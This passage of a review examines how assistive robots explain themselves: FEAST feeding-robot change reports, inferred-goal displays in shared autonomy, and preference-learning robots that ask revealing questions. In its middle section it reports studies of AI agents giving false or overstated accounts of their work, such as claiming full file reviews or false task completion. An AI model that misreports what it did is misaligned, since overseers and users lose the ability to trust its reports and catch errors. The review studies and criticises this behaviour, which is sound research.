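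In one of these, the imagined user wanted the robot to bring each bite without waiting for them to open their mouth as a signal. FEAST normally waits for a confirmation on the tablet and then for the open mouth. The therapist asked the robot to continue "without my signal", but the model removed the confirmation page instead of the open-mouth step. A second attempt, "Don't wait for my signal to transfer the bite", led to the same mistake.

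According to both change reports, the robot would no longer wait for the user's confirmation. A user could easily read that as success, because "confirmation" could refer to either wait. The therapist then asked whether the user still had to open their mouth or whether the robot could transfer a bite automatically. The answer was that the user still had to open it. The next request named the gesture: "Auto initiate bite transfer instead of waiting for me to open my mouth". This time, the change report described the right change.

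This exchange is the paper's best evidence for letting users ask questions, because the change reports had hidden the error and the robot's answer exposed it. The question was effective because the therapist asked about one observable event, the open mouth, and offered the robot two alternatives. The paper does not explain what prompted the question. The therapist may have suspected a misunderstanding from the wording or seen the arm still waiting. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* cites the therapist's test as validating adaptability and safety, but this exchange is more relevant to transparency.

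### How far the log supports the claim

Jenamani and colleagues conclude from the button exchange that transparency "helps users iteratively refine the system to meet their preferences". They describe Whitneck going through several rounds of questions and requests. In the log, Whitneck asked both questions right after the first request, then made the other four requests without asking anything more. Whitneck could see from the change reports that each of these attempts had gone wrong, and the robot's behaviour or an experimenter may also have helped.

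The claim is therefore stronger if "transparency" includes the change reports, as it does in the researchers' description of their system. Whitneck learned from the reports that the button applied to too many tools, and Howe learned that the robot had understood the reverse of his request. Fewer examples support the question page. One answer gave the terms for a successful speed request, another gave the word "sense", and the therapist's question revealed a hidden error.

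Even in these examples, a reader cannot tell whether Whitneck found the final wording before or after coaching, because the log lists the experimenters' explanations separately from the requests. Four of the eight explanations they gave in the first meal were about wording: how to rephrase speed requests so that they reached every tool, how to ask for buttons or sensors, how "initiate transfer" differs from "end transfer", and how to ask for other bites.

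The study also did not compare the robot with one that lacked the question page. The therapist compared changed settings with default ones, which tests whether people benefit from changing the robot, but users might have been able to make those changes with change reports alone. A direct test would give some users both features and others only the reports, introduce the same misunderstandings for everyone, and count the requests each person needed to correct them. Participants would also have more reason to question the robot if they had no experimenters to consult.

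Whitneck and Howe were co-authors as well as participants, so they were familiar with the robot's development. The researchers acknowledge that this may have lowered the participants' workload. It may also have given them a better idea than most people of what the robot could change, so they would have needed to ask less and found the answers easier to use. Several things could explain the absence of questions after the first meal, including the settings carried over from earlier meals, growing experience and the difficulty of reaching the page.

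### Reports and answers that look wrong

The log includes users' words and the generated replies, but not the settings stored after each change. Even so, some replies appear to conflict with the request or with other parts of the paper.

The answer about the "default action" is one of them. The button had become the signal only a moment earlier, at Whitneck's request, so the "default" in the answer seems to be the current setting. The model has no record of earlier values, which would explain the mistake.

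Howe asked the robot to let him signal the end of a wipe by holding his head still for five seconds, and to use this gesture only for wiping, not for eating or drinking. According to the robot's report, the system would now "keep the user's head still when wiping their mouth", which sounds as if the robot would restrain him. The setting itself was probably right, since the researchers describe him using the gesture, but a user who trusted the report might have cancelled it.

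After Howe asked for no ketchup on his apple, the report described apples as "only lightly dipped". That may accurately describe a compromise, if the robot could reduce the dipping depth but not skip the dip. A more serious doubt is whether the change affected only apples, the one food the report mentioned. FEAST uses a single dipping depth for every food, so if the model lowered it, Howe's chicken would also get less ketchup, though he had just asked for more. The report may have repeated his wording instead of describing what changed.

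Users also had trouble finding out the limits of a setting. When Whitneck asked for everything to come as close to the mouth as possible, the report gave the new distance as "0.07 units", without stating what the units were or that this was the limit. The figure matches the safety limit of 7 centimetres, which an experimenter later lowered to 6 because Whitneck needed the tools closer.

In the second scenario, the robot refused to bring the wiper within 3 centimetres of the face. When the therapist asked how close it could come, it answered 15 centimetres. That appears to conflict with Whitneck's 0.07, which had applied to wipes as well as food and drink. The limits may have differed between the tests, or the model may have reported the current distance instead of the minimum, but the paper does not settle this. The therapist then asked for the wiper to come "as close as possible", which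 works whether or not 15 centimetres is the true minimum.

In the last meal, a change was reported as successful but did not fully take effect. Whitneck asked the robot to wait 100 seconds before continuing by itself, and the report confirmed this for bites and drinks. A software bug affected the timer on the page for choosing the next task, so an experimenter had to set it to 100 by hand. Whitneck still found the countdown distracting during conversation and planned to make it "much longer" next time. But the only range the paper gives for such a wait ends at 100 seconds, so the software might well have rejected a longer setting.

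The robot answered five questions across both tests. Two of the answers, about the default action and the distance of the wiper, are doubtful. Five answers are far too few to estimate an error rate, but other researchers have tested similar systems on larger samples.

### How accurate generated accounts are in other systems

In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) studied a mobile robot that fetches objects and carries messages around a home. They created 20 situations that might puzzle a user, such as the robot not moving because it is plugged into its charger. They varied the instructions and questions to produce 180 cases. Three of the researchers checked whether each explanation contained the true cause and whether it contained anything false, without knowing which method had produced it.

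The HEXAR study compared three methods of explaining a robot's behaviour. In the first, a single language model read all the logs, much as FEAST's model reads all four of its records. In the second, five specialised programs each explained one part of the robot, such as navigation or speech, and a language model merged their explanations. The third, HEXAR itself, picked the program that best fitted the question and used only that one.

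| Method | True cause given | Something false included | Accurate on both counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model reads all the logs | 73% | 28% | 66% |
| All five programs, merged | 92% | 32% | 67% |
| One program, chosen for the question | 97% | 7% | 93% |

Irrelevant material seems to have caused many of the errors. For the robot on its charger, the merged explanation included the right cause but also a nonexistent fault in the plan. FEAST's model also receives much more than it needs for any one question. Its error rate could still be quite different from the single-model method's 34%, because Love and colleagues used a small model that runs on a home computer, and most of their questions were about the causes of failures. FEAST's users mainly asked about settings, which the model can look up.

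The accuracy of a robot's explanations also depends on the names in its records. Besch and colleagues tested their wheelchair-mounted arm's explanations in simulation, running each of 40 short episodes three times. The explanations were always correct when the robot had not located an object, but only 78.8% were correct when an action's precondition was not met. Many errors came from obscure labels. The robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", and the language model sometimes misidentified it as an IKEA bag. Adding a dictionary of such terms raised accuracy to 92.4%. A model given the camera image but not the robot's own records did considerably worse. FEAST's readable names should help it answer accurately.

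Reading from records also avoids the harder problem of getting a language model to explain its own decisions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model generates such explanations by the same process as its other output, without access to information about that process, so they can be coherent but misleading. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that models' explanations do help others predict what the models will do. However, about 7% of explanations from leading models and about 15% of those from small models misled every predictor.

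FEAST mostly avoids this difficulty because its answers draw on the behaviour trees. The exception is how the language model translates a request. If Whitneck had asked why a request about sips had changed all three tools, the answer would not have been in any of the records, because the reason lay inside the language model.

Change reports have a closer parallel in AI agents, language models that carry out tasks with software and then describe what they did. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures described by users. In 10.3% of these user reports, an agent misrepresented its own actions, and in 3.2% it gave a false account of the state of the system it was working in. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on tasks that required them to read a set of files. The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model,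 between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files.

The error rate can also change sharply with circumstances. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% when the researchers took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. These studies are more recent than FEAST, which used GPT-4o, so better models have not removed the problem.

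FEAST has some protection that these agents may lack, because the model that writes its change reports also receives the results of the software's checks. This is probably why so many reports mentioned a failure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends that designers add the same kind of safeguard, by testing or checking the system's state after each action, because agents do not reliably check their own claims. Most of the doubtful FEAST reports went wrong after this step, when the model described an update that had already been checked. Programmers face a similar risk when a coding agent describes its own changes. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) warns that such descriptions could mislead reviewers at scale, because agents write them without human oversight.

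One remedy is to rely less on the language model. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos and Ahsan (2026) take the facts from an ontology, a formal description of objects, events and the relations between them. Logical rules select the relevant facts, and the language model puts them into readable sentences and adapts the sentences to the user's feedback. The model could still distort a fact when wording it. If FEAST had also listed the old and new values in a fixed template below the generated summary, Howe could have seen whether the depth had changed for all his food.

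### Asking a question with a tool at the mouth

FEAST's users could open the question page only from the screen for choosing the next task. After a bite or sip, that screen appears for only ten seconds by default. Users could not open the page while the arm was moving or waiting in front of their face. Jenamani and colleagues note that many of the 20 questions users asked experimenters could have gone to the robot. They suggest that this limited access may also explain why both users thought transparency could be improved.

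The users needed information most during a transfer. Over several days, they often forgot how they had set up the robot and which gesture it was waiting for. Voice prompts could have reminded them, but both users turned the voice off when they ate with other people and relied on the tablet instead.

The tablet was no help to Howe while he was having his mouth wiped. The gesture to finish was holding his head still, but the wiper kept him from checking the screen. Even with a clear view and the question page open, he would have had trouble asking a question, because he moves the pointer with his head and doing so would have broken the gesture.

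Howe suggested a small display on the gripper, or being able to say "Hey robot, what am I supposed to do right now?" Speaking may be awkward with a fork or a cloth at the mouth, and a display would avoid that. The display would not need a language model either, because the behaviour tree already contains the current step and the signal that ends it. The software could copy a fixed line such as "Hold your head still to finish" to the display.

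## Showing the user which goal the robot has inferred

FEAST's users put their wishes into words, which gives the software a request to report back on, but a person steering a robot arm with a joystick makes no such request. If a controller helps with the steering, it must infer from the joystick movements which object the person wants, and it may change this inferred goal several times during one reach. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to show people the inferred goal while they steer, and how much detail to include.

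### How a joystick and a controller share one arm

Researchers call this arrangement shared autonomy. It suits people with motor impairments because a joystick moves in only a few directions, while an arm with seven joints can move in many. The controller came from an earlier study, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*. It finds objects with a camera on the arm's wrist, picks the one the user most probably wants, and blends two commands:

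u = (1 − α)u_h + αu_r

Here u_h is the user's command, u_r is the controller's command towards the inferred goal, and α is the controller's share, which rises with its confidence. In the 2025 study, α could not exceed 0.8, so the user always kept some control. If the user lets go of the joystick, the controller takes over.

The controller calculates its confidence in each object as 0.3(u_h · u_g) + 0.7e^(−d), where u_g is the direction from the gripper to the object and d is the distance. The first term is large when the user steers towards the object, and the second is large when the gripper is close to it.

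An invented example shows how this can go wrong. The user wants a can 30 cm straight ahead, and a cup stands 10 cm away, ahead and to the right. Writing directions as (right, forward), the can lies at (0, 1) and the cup at (0.6, 0.8). The user pushes the joystick straight forward. With distances in metres, the confidence scores are:

- cup: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × e^(−0.1) = 0.87
- can: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × e^(−0.3) = 0.82

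The controller picks the cup, because its nearness outweighs the user's perfect aim at the can. If α is at its maximum, the arm receives this command:

u = 0.2 × (0, 1) + 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.48, 0.84)

At the study's speed of 5 cm per second, the gripper drifts about 2.4 cm to the right in the first second, although the user has not steered right. As far as the user can tell, the joystick might be faulty or the arm might be avoiding an obstacle. A user who doesn't know the reason will probably keep pushing towards the can to counter the drift.

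A user who knew that the controller had picked the cup could push hard left for a moment. The arm would still drift right at first, since the blend would be (0.28, 0.64). But confidence in the cup would fall to 0.45, below the can's 0.52, and the controller would switch to the can.

Users sometimes steer against a robot that has inferred the wrong goal. In one task of Belsare and colleagues' 2025 study, 18 participants had to reach an object behind two others, using a comparison controller that had information about only the front two. "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" one participant said as it alternated between the two wrong objects. Average frustration was 5.3 out of 7 with this controller, compared with 1.6 with the joystick alone and 2.1 with the team's own controller, which could detect all three objects. Steering could not make the comparison controller pick the right object,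 but a display of its inferred goal might have shown users that the object was missing from its list.

### One controller, four displays

For the 2026 study, Belsare and colleagues recruited 25 people on a university campus. In the shelving task, participants put drinks on the top shelf and mustard bottles on the bottom one. In the sorting task, they picked a pasta box, a plastic bottle and a metal can out of six crowded objects and dropped each into the right recycling bin. Everyone did both tasks in six conditions:

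- the joystick alone
- the joystick and the controller, with no display
- a single box around the inferred goal, on a tablet showing the scene
- boxes around all candidate objects, with names, confidence scores and colours from red to green
- a voice that named the inferred goal whenever it changed
- a voice that gave the confidence for every object above 40%

The last five conditions used the same controller, so any differences between them came from what people saw or heard and how they then steered. The researchers tested seven hypotheses. In the table, F, W and χ² are test statistics, and p is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the conditions made no difference.

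| Hypothesis | Result | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feedback improves the match between the inferred goal and the real one | Shelving F(4, 96) = 8.15, sorting F(4, 96) = 20.89, both p < 0.001 | Yes |
| 2. Feedback reduces corrective input | Shelving F(4, 96) = 18.56, sorting F(4, 96) = 9.49, both p < 0.001 | Yes |
| 3. People understand the robot better with visual than spoken feedback | W = 31.0, p = 0.001 | Yes |
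| 4. People trust the robot more with visual than spoken feedback | W = 28.0, p = 0.001 | Yes |
| 5. People trust the robot more with feedback than without | Significant only for the single box in sorting: 5.52 against 4.56 out of 7, corrected p = 0.033 | In one case |
| 6. People prefer full feedback to the best guess alone | Preferences uneven: shelving χ² = 27.56, p < 0.001; sorting χ² = 19.40, p = 0.0016 | Mixed |
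| 7. People prefer visual to spoken feedback | Shelving χ² = 20.48, p < 0.001; sorting χ² = 11.12, p = 0.003 | Yes |

The first result is the most important for correction. With any of the four kinds of feedback, the inferred goal matched the right object more of the time than with none, and the four kinds did not differ significantly. Since the controller had not changed, people must have been steering in ways that made its inferences more accurate. They may have pushed away from a wrong object, as in the example with the cup, or let go when the inferred goal was right. The analysis does not distinguish between these explanations.

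The second result is less direct than its name suggests. The researchers counted how often the inferred goal switched during a trial, reasoning that only the user's steering could cause a switch. But correcting a wrong guess also requires a switch, so the count does not distinguish useful corrections from wavering. A user who gave in and let the arm go to the wrong object would also have a low count. This is unlikely to explain the drop, though, because the first result showed that the inferred goal was right more often.

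Participants compared visual and spoken feedback only overall, at the end of the study, so their dislike of the longer announcements may have lowered their opinion of speech in general. One participant called the longer announcements "so distracting that I couldn't concentrate on the task at all". Users can look at a screen when it suits them, but they can't choose when to hear an announcement, and announcements are most frequent when the inferred goal keeps changing. A few people did like the short announcements, which let them keep their eyes on the arm.

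### The best guess or all of them

After each task, participants chose their favourite condition.

| Condition | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick alone | 4% | 8% |
| Controller, no feedback | 8% | 4% |
| Voice, best guess | 12% | 16% |
| Voice, guesses with confidence | 0% | 8% |
| Screen, best guess | 24% | 48% |
| Screen, all guesses with confidence | 52% | 16% |

In the simpler shelving task, about twice as many people preferred the full visual display as preferred the single box. In the cluttered sorting task, three times as many preferred the single box. Belsare and colleagues attribute this reversal to clutter. One participant enjoyed seeing the confidence numbers during shelving but said of the sorting task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers."

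That explanation is plausible, but the groups are small. The percentages represent 13 people against 6 in shelving and 12 against 4 in sorting, and neither lead would be significant on its own by a simple sign test (p is about 0.17 and 0.08). The tasks also differed in more than clutter, since sorting had a fixed order and three destinations. If everyone did the shelving first, some people may have lost interest in the numbers by the second task. The researchers also describe spoken feedback as more popular than none in both tasks, but in shelving the two tied at 12%.

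People liked the full display in the shelving task, but it did not significantly improve the match between inferred and real goals compared with the single box. A sensible default would be to show the single box and let users see the other guesses if they want to.

Showing the robot's planned path may be more useful than showing confidence scores. In *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, Brooks and Szafir (2020) gave 27 people augmented-reality headsets to wear while they steered a robot arm to grasp objects. One group saw no markings, another saw a sphere around the inferred goal, and a third saw the sphere and the controller's planned path. People without markings kept their hands off the controls for 33% of the movement. This rose to 39% with the sphere alone, which was not a significant change, and to 58% with the sphere and path together. Ratings of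 how predictable the arm was followed the same pattern.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that the inferred goal is enough. A user needs to know the goal to notice a wrong guess, but may also need to know that an odd-looking detour is part of the plan before letting go of the joystick. The full display in the 2026 study showed alternative goals and confidence scores but no path, so the study did not test whether showing the path helps. Brooks and Szafir also had only nine people in each group, so they could have missed a modest benefit from the sphere alone.

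Studies comparing how much information a robot displays are hard to interpret when the robot's behaviour also changes. Aharony, Krakovski and Edan (2023), in *A transparency-based action model implemented in a robotic physical trainer*, found that 21 older adults preferred an exercise robot that gave them more information. But that version also based the number of repetitions on the user's performance, while the other chose the number at random, so participants may have preferred the better training plan rather than the extra information.

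It is unclear how well the 2026 study's results apply to the people who most need such arms. Its participants were 28 years old on average, and the researchers list tests with people who have motor impairments as future work. Someone with a tremor gives the controller a noisier signal, which could lead to more wrong guesses and make a display more valuable. But they might also be less able to push sharply away from a wrong object or hold the joystick still to signal agreement. A tablet also has to be in view, and Howe lost sight of his whenever the FEAST robot wiped his mouth.

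### Letting go as an answer

When users can see the goal the robot has inferred, their steering can also indicate whether they agree with it. Without a display, a user who lets go of the joystick may be content, confused or tired. If a screen shows the object the user wants, letting go probably means that the user accepts the robot's choice.

Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, built this idea into the controller. They first showed the robot's confidence in each goal, as percentages, to 25 people online and 10 in person. Both groups steered less than they did without the percentages. They also concluded that people intervene more when the robot is wrong, but the evidence for this is weaker because the statistics they report are for the overall drop in steering.

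They then changed the controller's model of the user. It assumes that people choose inputs with a low cost:

Q = dist(s + a, θ) − dist(s, θ) + b(θ)‖a‖

Here s is the arm's position, a is the user's input, θ is the user's goal, and b(θ) is the displayed confidence in that goal. The first two terms together are negative when the input brings the arm closer to the goal, and the last term penalises effort. The usual model leaves out b(θ), so it penalises effort equally whatever the robot has inferred. In the new model, a user whose goal already has a confidence of 0.9 has little reason to push, while one whose goal is at 0.1 can push with little penalty. The controller therefore treats a released joystick as support for its leading guess. In a test with 12 people and three kitchen tasks, users steered less with this model than with the old one, using the same display. If a user let go because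 of fatigue or a muscle spasm while the display showed the wrong goal, the controller would become more confident in that goal.

A robot's motion can reveal its inferred goal without a screen. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) made the controller favour movements typical of someone heading for the inferred goal and untypical of someone heading for the nearest alternative. In a simulation with two neighbouring objects, 20 people steered a dot and answered questions at the halfway point. With ordinary assistance, they thought the robot had understood them in 38% of trials and correctly named its inferred goal in 54%, barely better than chance. With legible motion, both figures were 96% or 99%, depending on how strongly the controller exaggerated its movements. Some people found the strongest setting too assertive.

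On a real arm, 15 people used 27% less steering effort with legible motion, though each reach took 12% longer. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the controller infers the wrong goal with high confidence. In the example with the can and the cup, a legible arm might swing further right. The user would notice the mistake sooner but would have to counter a stronger movement.

### Telling the user before the arm moves

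When a robot brings a fork or a razor to someone's body, the user may need information before the movement starts. For *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, six people with disabilities designed imaginary restaurant robots, and they wanted the robots to communicate very little. "Just beep", one suggested. They preferred beeps, lights or simple screens to speech that would interrupt the conversation. FEAST's users similarly silenced their robot when they were with other people. But the six participants wanted a signal before the robot moved, and one proposed a red, yellow and green light to show what it was about to do. Because the robots were imaginary, the study cannot show whether a light would be enough in practice.

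*CoRI* (Wang, Küçüktabak and colleagues, 2025), a system that describes an upcoming movement in words, gives much more information. It starts with a camera image and the robot's planned path. It splits the path wherever the gripper opens or closes, contact with the body starts or stops, or the arm pauses for more than two seconds. It then draws each piece onto the image, using colours to show speed and force. One language model interprets the pictures, and another writes a sentence for each piece, including anything the user needs to do.

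The robot speaks the first sentence before it starts to move. After that, each movement begins halfway through the sentence that describes it, so the user gets a short warning and the arm doesn't have to pause.

Sixteen people tried CoRI in feeding, simulated bathing and simulated shaving, and compared it with silence and with a scripted line of the form "I'm moving towards your elbow". On 7-point scales, they rated CoRI significantly higher than either alternative for how well they could understand and predict the robot, and higher than the script on all four questions about the communication itself (p < 0.01 throughout). One of those four was whether the robot made clear what the user should do, and the script was at a disadvantage there because it contained no instructions.

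The researchers also used a language model to estimate the probability that each sentence followed from a full description of the planned movement. CoRI averaged 0.95 in every task, while the script ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. This score penalises false statements but not omissions. The study did not measure trust or comfort. CoRI also needs a path planned in advance, so it could not describe an arm whose course changes with every push of a joystick.

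In *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later study by an overlapping team, 18 older adults changed the robot's position, speed and force by voice while it was moving. "Go slower" halves the speed by default. The robot confirms the change in a sentence or, if the request is unclear, changes nothing and asks what the user meant. Participants rated this version as more transparent and interactive than one that made changes silently. As with FEAST's change reports, a language model writes the confirmation. It does so at the same time as it chooses the change, so the sentence describes the planned change and does not verify what the arm will do.

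Whether users welcome such confirmations depends on how serious a mistake would be. In *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues, 2026), 32 people gave instructions to robots that either confirmed their understanding aloud or simply acted. Participants found the interaction least effortful when a silent robot understood them correctly, but when it misunderstood, they had to discover and repair the mistake. When errors had serious consequences, they valued the confirmation despite the extra effort.

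A robot can use its uncertainty about the goal to decide when to confirm it with the user, since it doesn't know when it is wrong. *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (2021) combined a visual display of the inferred goal, which users could check at any time, with touch signals that drew their attention when the robot needed more teaching. Participants preferred the combination to either part alone. Similarly, a feeding robot could use a light before an ordinary bite and a spoken confirmation before it first brings the fork closer to the face than usual.

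## Robots that choose how much of their learning to reveal

In the cases so far, the user acts first, by sending a request or pushing a joystick, but some robots that learn preferences start the exchange themselves. The robot shows the user two movements, asks which is better, and uses the answers from several rounds to estimate what the user wants. Its questions also give the user clues about what it is still unsure of, but these clues can be wrong. Habibian and colleagues studied this problem with the dish-stacking arm, whose reward function R = θ·Φ scores a path by its height and its distance from the stack. They designed a robot that accounts for how the user will interpret a question before asking it.

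### Learning from a choice between two paths

Answering such questions takes less effort than demonstrating a task. Guiding a robot arm by hand means coordinating several joints at once, which some users cannot do. Demonstrations can also misrepresent what people want. Habibian and colleagues cite research in which people preferred an autonomous car to drive more cautiously than they had themselves.

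The robot starts with many candidate weights θ and a probability for each. Its software assumes that users usually pick the path with the higher score but sometimes slip, especially when the scores are close. A common form of this assumption is:

P(user picks path 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Here R₁ and R₂ are the scores of the two paths under a given θ. After each answer, the software raises the probability of the weights that made that answer likely and lowers the probability of the rest. Habibian and colleagues also let users reply "I don't know".

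To learn quickly, the robot asks about the pair of paths with the highest expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about θ before the answer minus the average uncertainty after it. Uncertainty is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has an uncertainty of one bit.

### How an informative question misleads

Suppose the arm has learned to put the dishes on the stack but not how high to carry them. It gives equal probability to two sets of weights. Both have −0.8 for stacking distance, but the weight for height is −0.6 in one (the user wants the dishes low) and +0.6 in the other (the user wants them high). With invented numbers, it can show three paths:

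| Path | Stacking distance | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Low: stays near the table and stacks | 0 | 0.2 |
| Arch: rises, then comes down to stack | 0 | 0.8 |
| High: stays up and misses the stack | 0.3 | 1.0 |

If the robot shows the low and high paths, a user who wants the dishes low picks the low path 67% of the time, and one who wants them high picks it 44% of the time. If it shows the low path and the arch, these users pick the low path 59% and 41% of the time, respectively. The first pair distinguishes the two kinds of user better, so a robot that maximises information gain shows that pair.

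The user then sees one path that stacks the dishes and one that doesn't, and may conclude that the robot still has to learn about stacking. The user might then waste time teaching the robot about stacking again, or refuse to let it work by itself.

### Scoring a question by what it reveals

Habibian and colleagues summarise what the robot has learned by how it is likely to behave. For each candidate θ, the software finds the best path and records its features. It then calculates the mean and standard deviation (SD) of each feature across the candidates. In the example, the best path is the low one for the first set of weights and the arch for the second. Stacking distance therefore has a mean and an SD of 0, while height has a mean of 0.5 and an SD of 0.3. Habibian and colleagues use the same four numbers, which they call z*, to illustrate a robot that is sure about stacking and unsure about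 height.

They assume that a person reads a question in a similar way, from the mean μ and SD σ of the features in the paths shown. A person who thinks the robot has learned z expects questions that resemble z:

P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ, σ) − z‖²)

The closer a question's means and SDs are to z*, the better it conveys what the robot has learned.

| Pair shown | Stacking distance, mean and SD | Height, mean and SD | Revealing score | Information gain |
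|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low and high | 0.15, 0.15 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.94 | 0.040 bits |
| Low and arch | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.023 bits |

The robot combines the two aims by choosing the question that maximises:

information gain + λ × b(z*)

Here b(z*) is the probability the person would give the correct summary after the last few questions, and λ sets how much weight this probability gets. If the raw scores in the table are used as b(z*), the robot shows the low path and the arch whenever λ is above about 0.27. It learns a little less from the answer, but the user sees that both paths stack the dishes.

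The formula does not quite match one of the researchers' illustrations, in which a purely revealing question shows two paths that wander up and down with the same average height, so the answer teaches the robot nothing. If "height" means average height, the two paths have no spread. If both averages were 0.5, the pair would score only 0.91, less than the misleading pair.

The two aims conflict more clearly late in the learning. When the robot has little uncertainty left, its most revealing question asks the user to choose between two near-copies of the path it has learned, and the robot learns almost nothing from the answer. Habibian and colleagues proved that their robot moves towards such questions over time, provided that the user's preferences stay fixed and the answers are consistent. This happens because the information gain shrinks towards zero, so the revealing term determines which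 question the robot asks.

Those late questions are still useful. Habibian and colleagues point out that a robot can be certain but wrong, because the user answered a few questions badly or has since changed their mind. Seeing the learned path gives the user a chance to notice the error.

### Whether people read the questions correctly

In simulations with 100 artificial users, the users learned no more about what the robot had learned from questions chosen only to inform the robot than from random questions. The robot learned no faster when its questions were chosen only to reveal its learning than when they were random. The combined method did well at both informing the robot and revealing its learning. But the artificial users interpreted questions by the same formula that the robot used to choose them, so only a test with real people could show whether the formula was right.

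Habibian and colleagues first showed 50 people online videos of a robot arm asking revealing questions. The robot had to learn three preferences: how high to move, how far to stay from a ball and whether to finish above a bowl. After each set of three questions, participants rated how well the robot understood each preference, from 1 to 5. When the robot was unsure only about height, they rated its understanding 1.96 points higher for the ball than for height, and 1.44 points higher for the bowl than for height. When it was unsure about both height and the ball, they rated its understanding about 1.4 points higher for the bowl than for either of the other two.

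Ten people then taught a real robot arm to stack dishes, mark targets and sort objects. They did each task twice, once with a robot that considered only information gain and once with one that used the combined method, and answered eight questions each time. They found the combined method's questions easier to answer (F(1, 78) = 11.12), more revealing (F = 27.81) and better focused on what the robot was unsure about (F = 10.55; all p < 0.01). Their ratings of the final behaviour did not differ significantly (p = 0.233), but a study this small could easily miss a modest loss in learning.

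The survey asked about one possible drawback of a robot that repeats what it has learned, using the statement "The robot kept asking things I thought it already knew". Answers to it did not agree with those to the other item on the same scale, so the researchers left the scale out of their analysis and the drawback went unmeasured.

A second study with ten new people tested whether this understanding is useful. In one task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After twelve questions from the combined robot, participants recognised that it had learned the right shelf and position but not the cup. With the information-only robot, they gave middling ratings to all three preferences, including the two it had learned.

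In the other task, participants could stop teaching and put the robot to work whenever they thought it was ready. The robot typically learned enough within two to four questions. Participants deployed the combined robot after about six, but with the information-only robot they answered all twelve and never chose to deploy it. So users can answer fewer questions in total when the questions are revealing, even though each one may teach the robot slightly less.

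The comparison leaves out an obvious alternative, in which the robot asks the most informative questions and lets the user see its current best path at any time. The user would then not have to infer from the questions whether the robot was ready.

### Correcting an arm that displays its learning

A robot can also show its learning directly. The review by Habibian and colleagues ends with a case study in which 12 people taught a robot arm to assemble a chair by physically moving the arm to the right places. The arm started with a rough policy. Participants watched it work and stepped in when they saw a mistake, and the software retrained the policy to match their corrections.

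To estimate its own uncertainty, the software trained several neural networks on the same corrections, each from a different random start. If their proposed movements were close together, it counted the robot as confident, and if they diverged beyond a threshold, as unsure. Each participant taught the arm in three conditions:

- with no display, so that only the arm's movements gave clues
- with a screen that marked the places the arm had learned to reach, in green if it was confident and red if it was unsure
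- with the same markers in an augmented-reality headset, and a wristband that squeezed when the arm approached a place it was unsure about

In 35% of trials without a display, participants misjudged which chair leg the arm was working on, so their corrections were for a task it wasn't attempting. In one example, the arm was reaching for the leftmost leg and the participant moved it to the rightmost. With either display, participants identified the leg correctly every time. The arm also placed the legs more accurately after participants taught it with a display, and most accurately with the headset and wristband.

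This is unusually direct evidence that transparency improves correction, because the study measured both what people understood and what their corrections achieved. The gain in accuracy may also come partly from averaging, which can improve a policy by itself. As the researchers describe the method, the display conditions averaged the output of several networks, while the condition without a display used one. That possibility doesn't affect the finding about the chair legs.

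The headset and wristband were also tested together, so their separate effects are unknown. People learned from the headset's markers, but several preferred the screen because the headset was heavy and uncomfortable. One participant wrote that the screen "helped me see exactly when to correct the robot", while another disliked having to look away from the arm.

The marker turns green when the networks agree, even if they have all learned the same wrong position. The user can still catch the mistake because the marker also shows where the arm will go.

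### Letting the teacher see progress

The early work on revealing questions used features with plain names, such as height. Newer systems often extract features from recorded movements, and these features may have no names. Users then need even more to judge the robot by the behaviour it shows them.

*Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains why a robot that chooses its questions only to gain information can seem to make no progress. The robot learns most from options that score equally under its current estimate of the user's preferences, because it can't predict which one the user will choose. In a feature space centred on zero, these options score near zero, which is mediocre. As the estimate approaches the user's true preferences, the user also finds the options mediocre, and so sees no improvement even though the robot is learning.

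An alternative is CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that tries random variations on its current best guess and moves towards those the user ranks highly. Its options improve over time but tend to look alike, which makes them hard to rank. Dennler and colleagues' method, CMA-ES-IG, generates a larger batch of variations, groups similar ones and shows the user the centre of each group, so the options still improve but stay easy to tell apart.

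Fourteen people used all three methods to teach a robot arm to hand them objects and to teach a small tabletop robot to express emotions through gestures. They ranked three behaviours at a time. The first two scores below run from 0 to 8, and the last from 0 (least preferred method) to 2 (most preferred).

| Method | Robot seemed to adapt | Ease of use | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.18 | 5.50 | 1.48 |
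| CMA-ES | 4.69 | 4.87 | 0.89 |
| Information gain only | 4.48 | 5.13 | 0.63 |

CMA-ES-IG scored significantly higher than both alternatives for adaptation and preference. For ease of use, it beat only plain CMA-ES, which suggests that distinct options make ranking easy.

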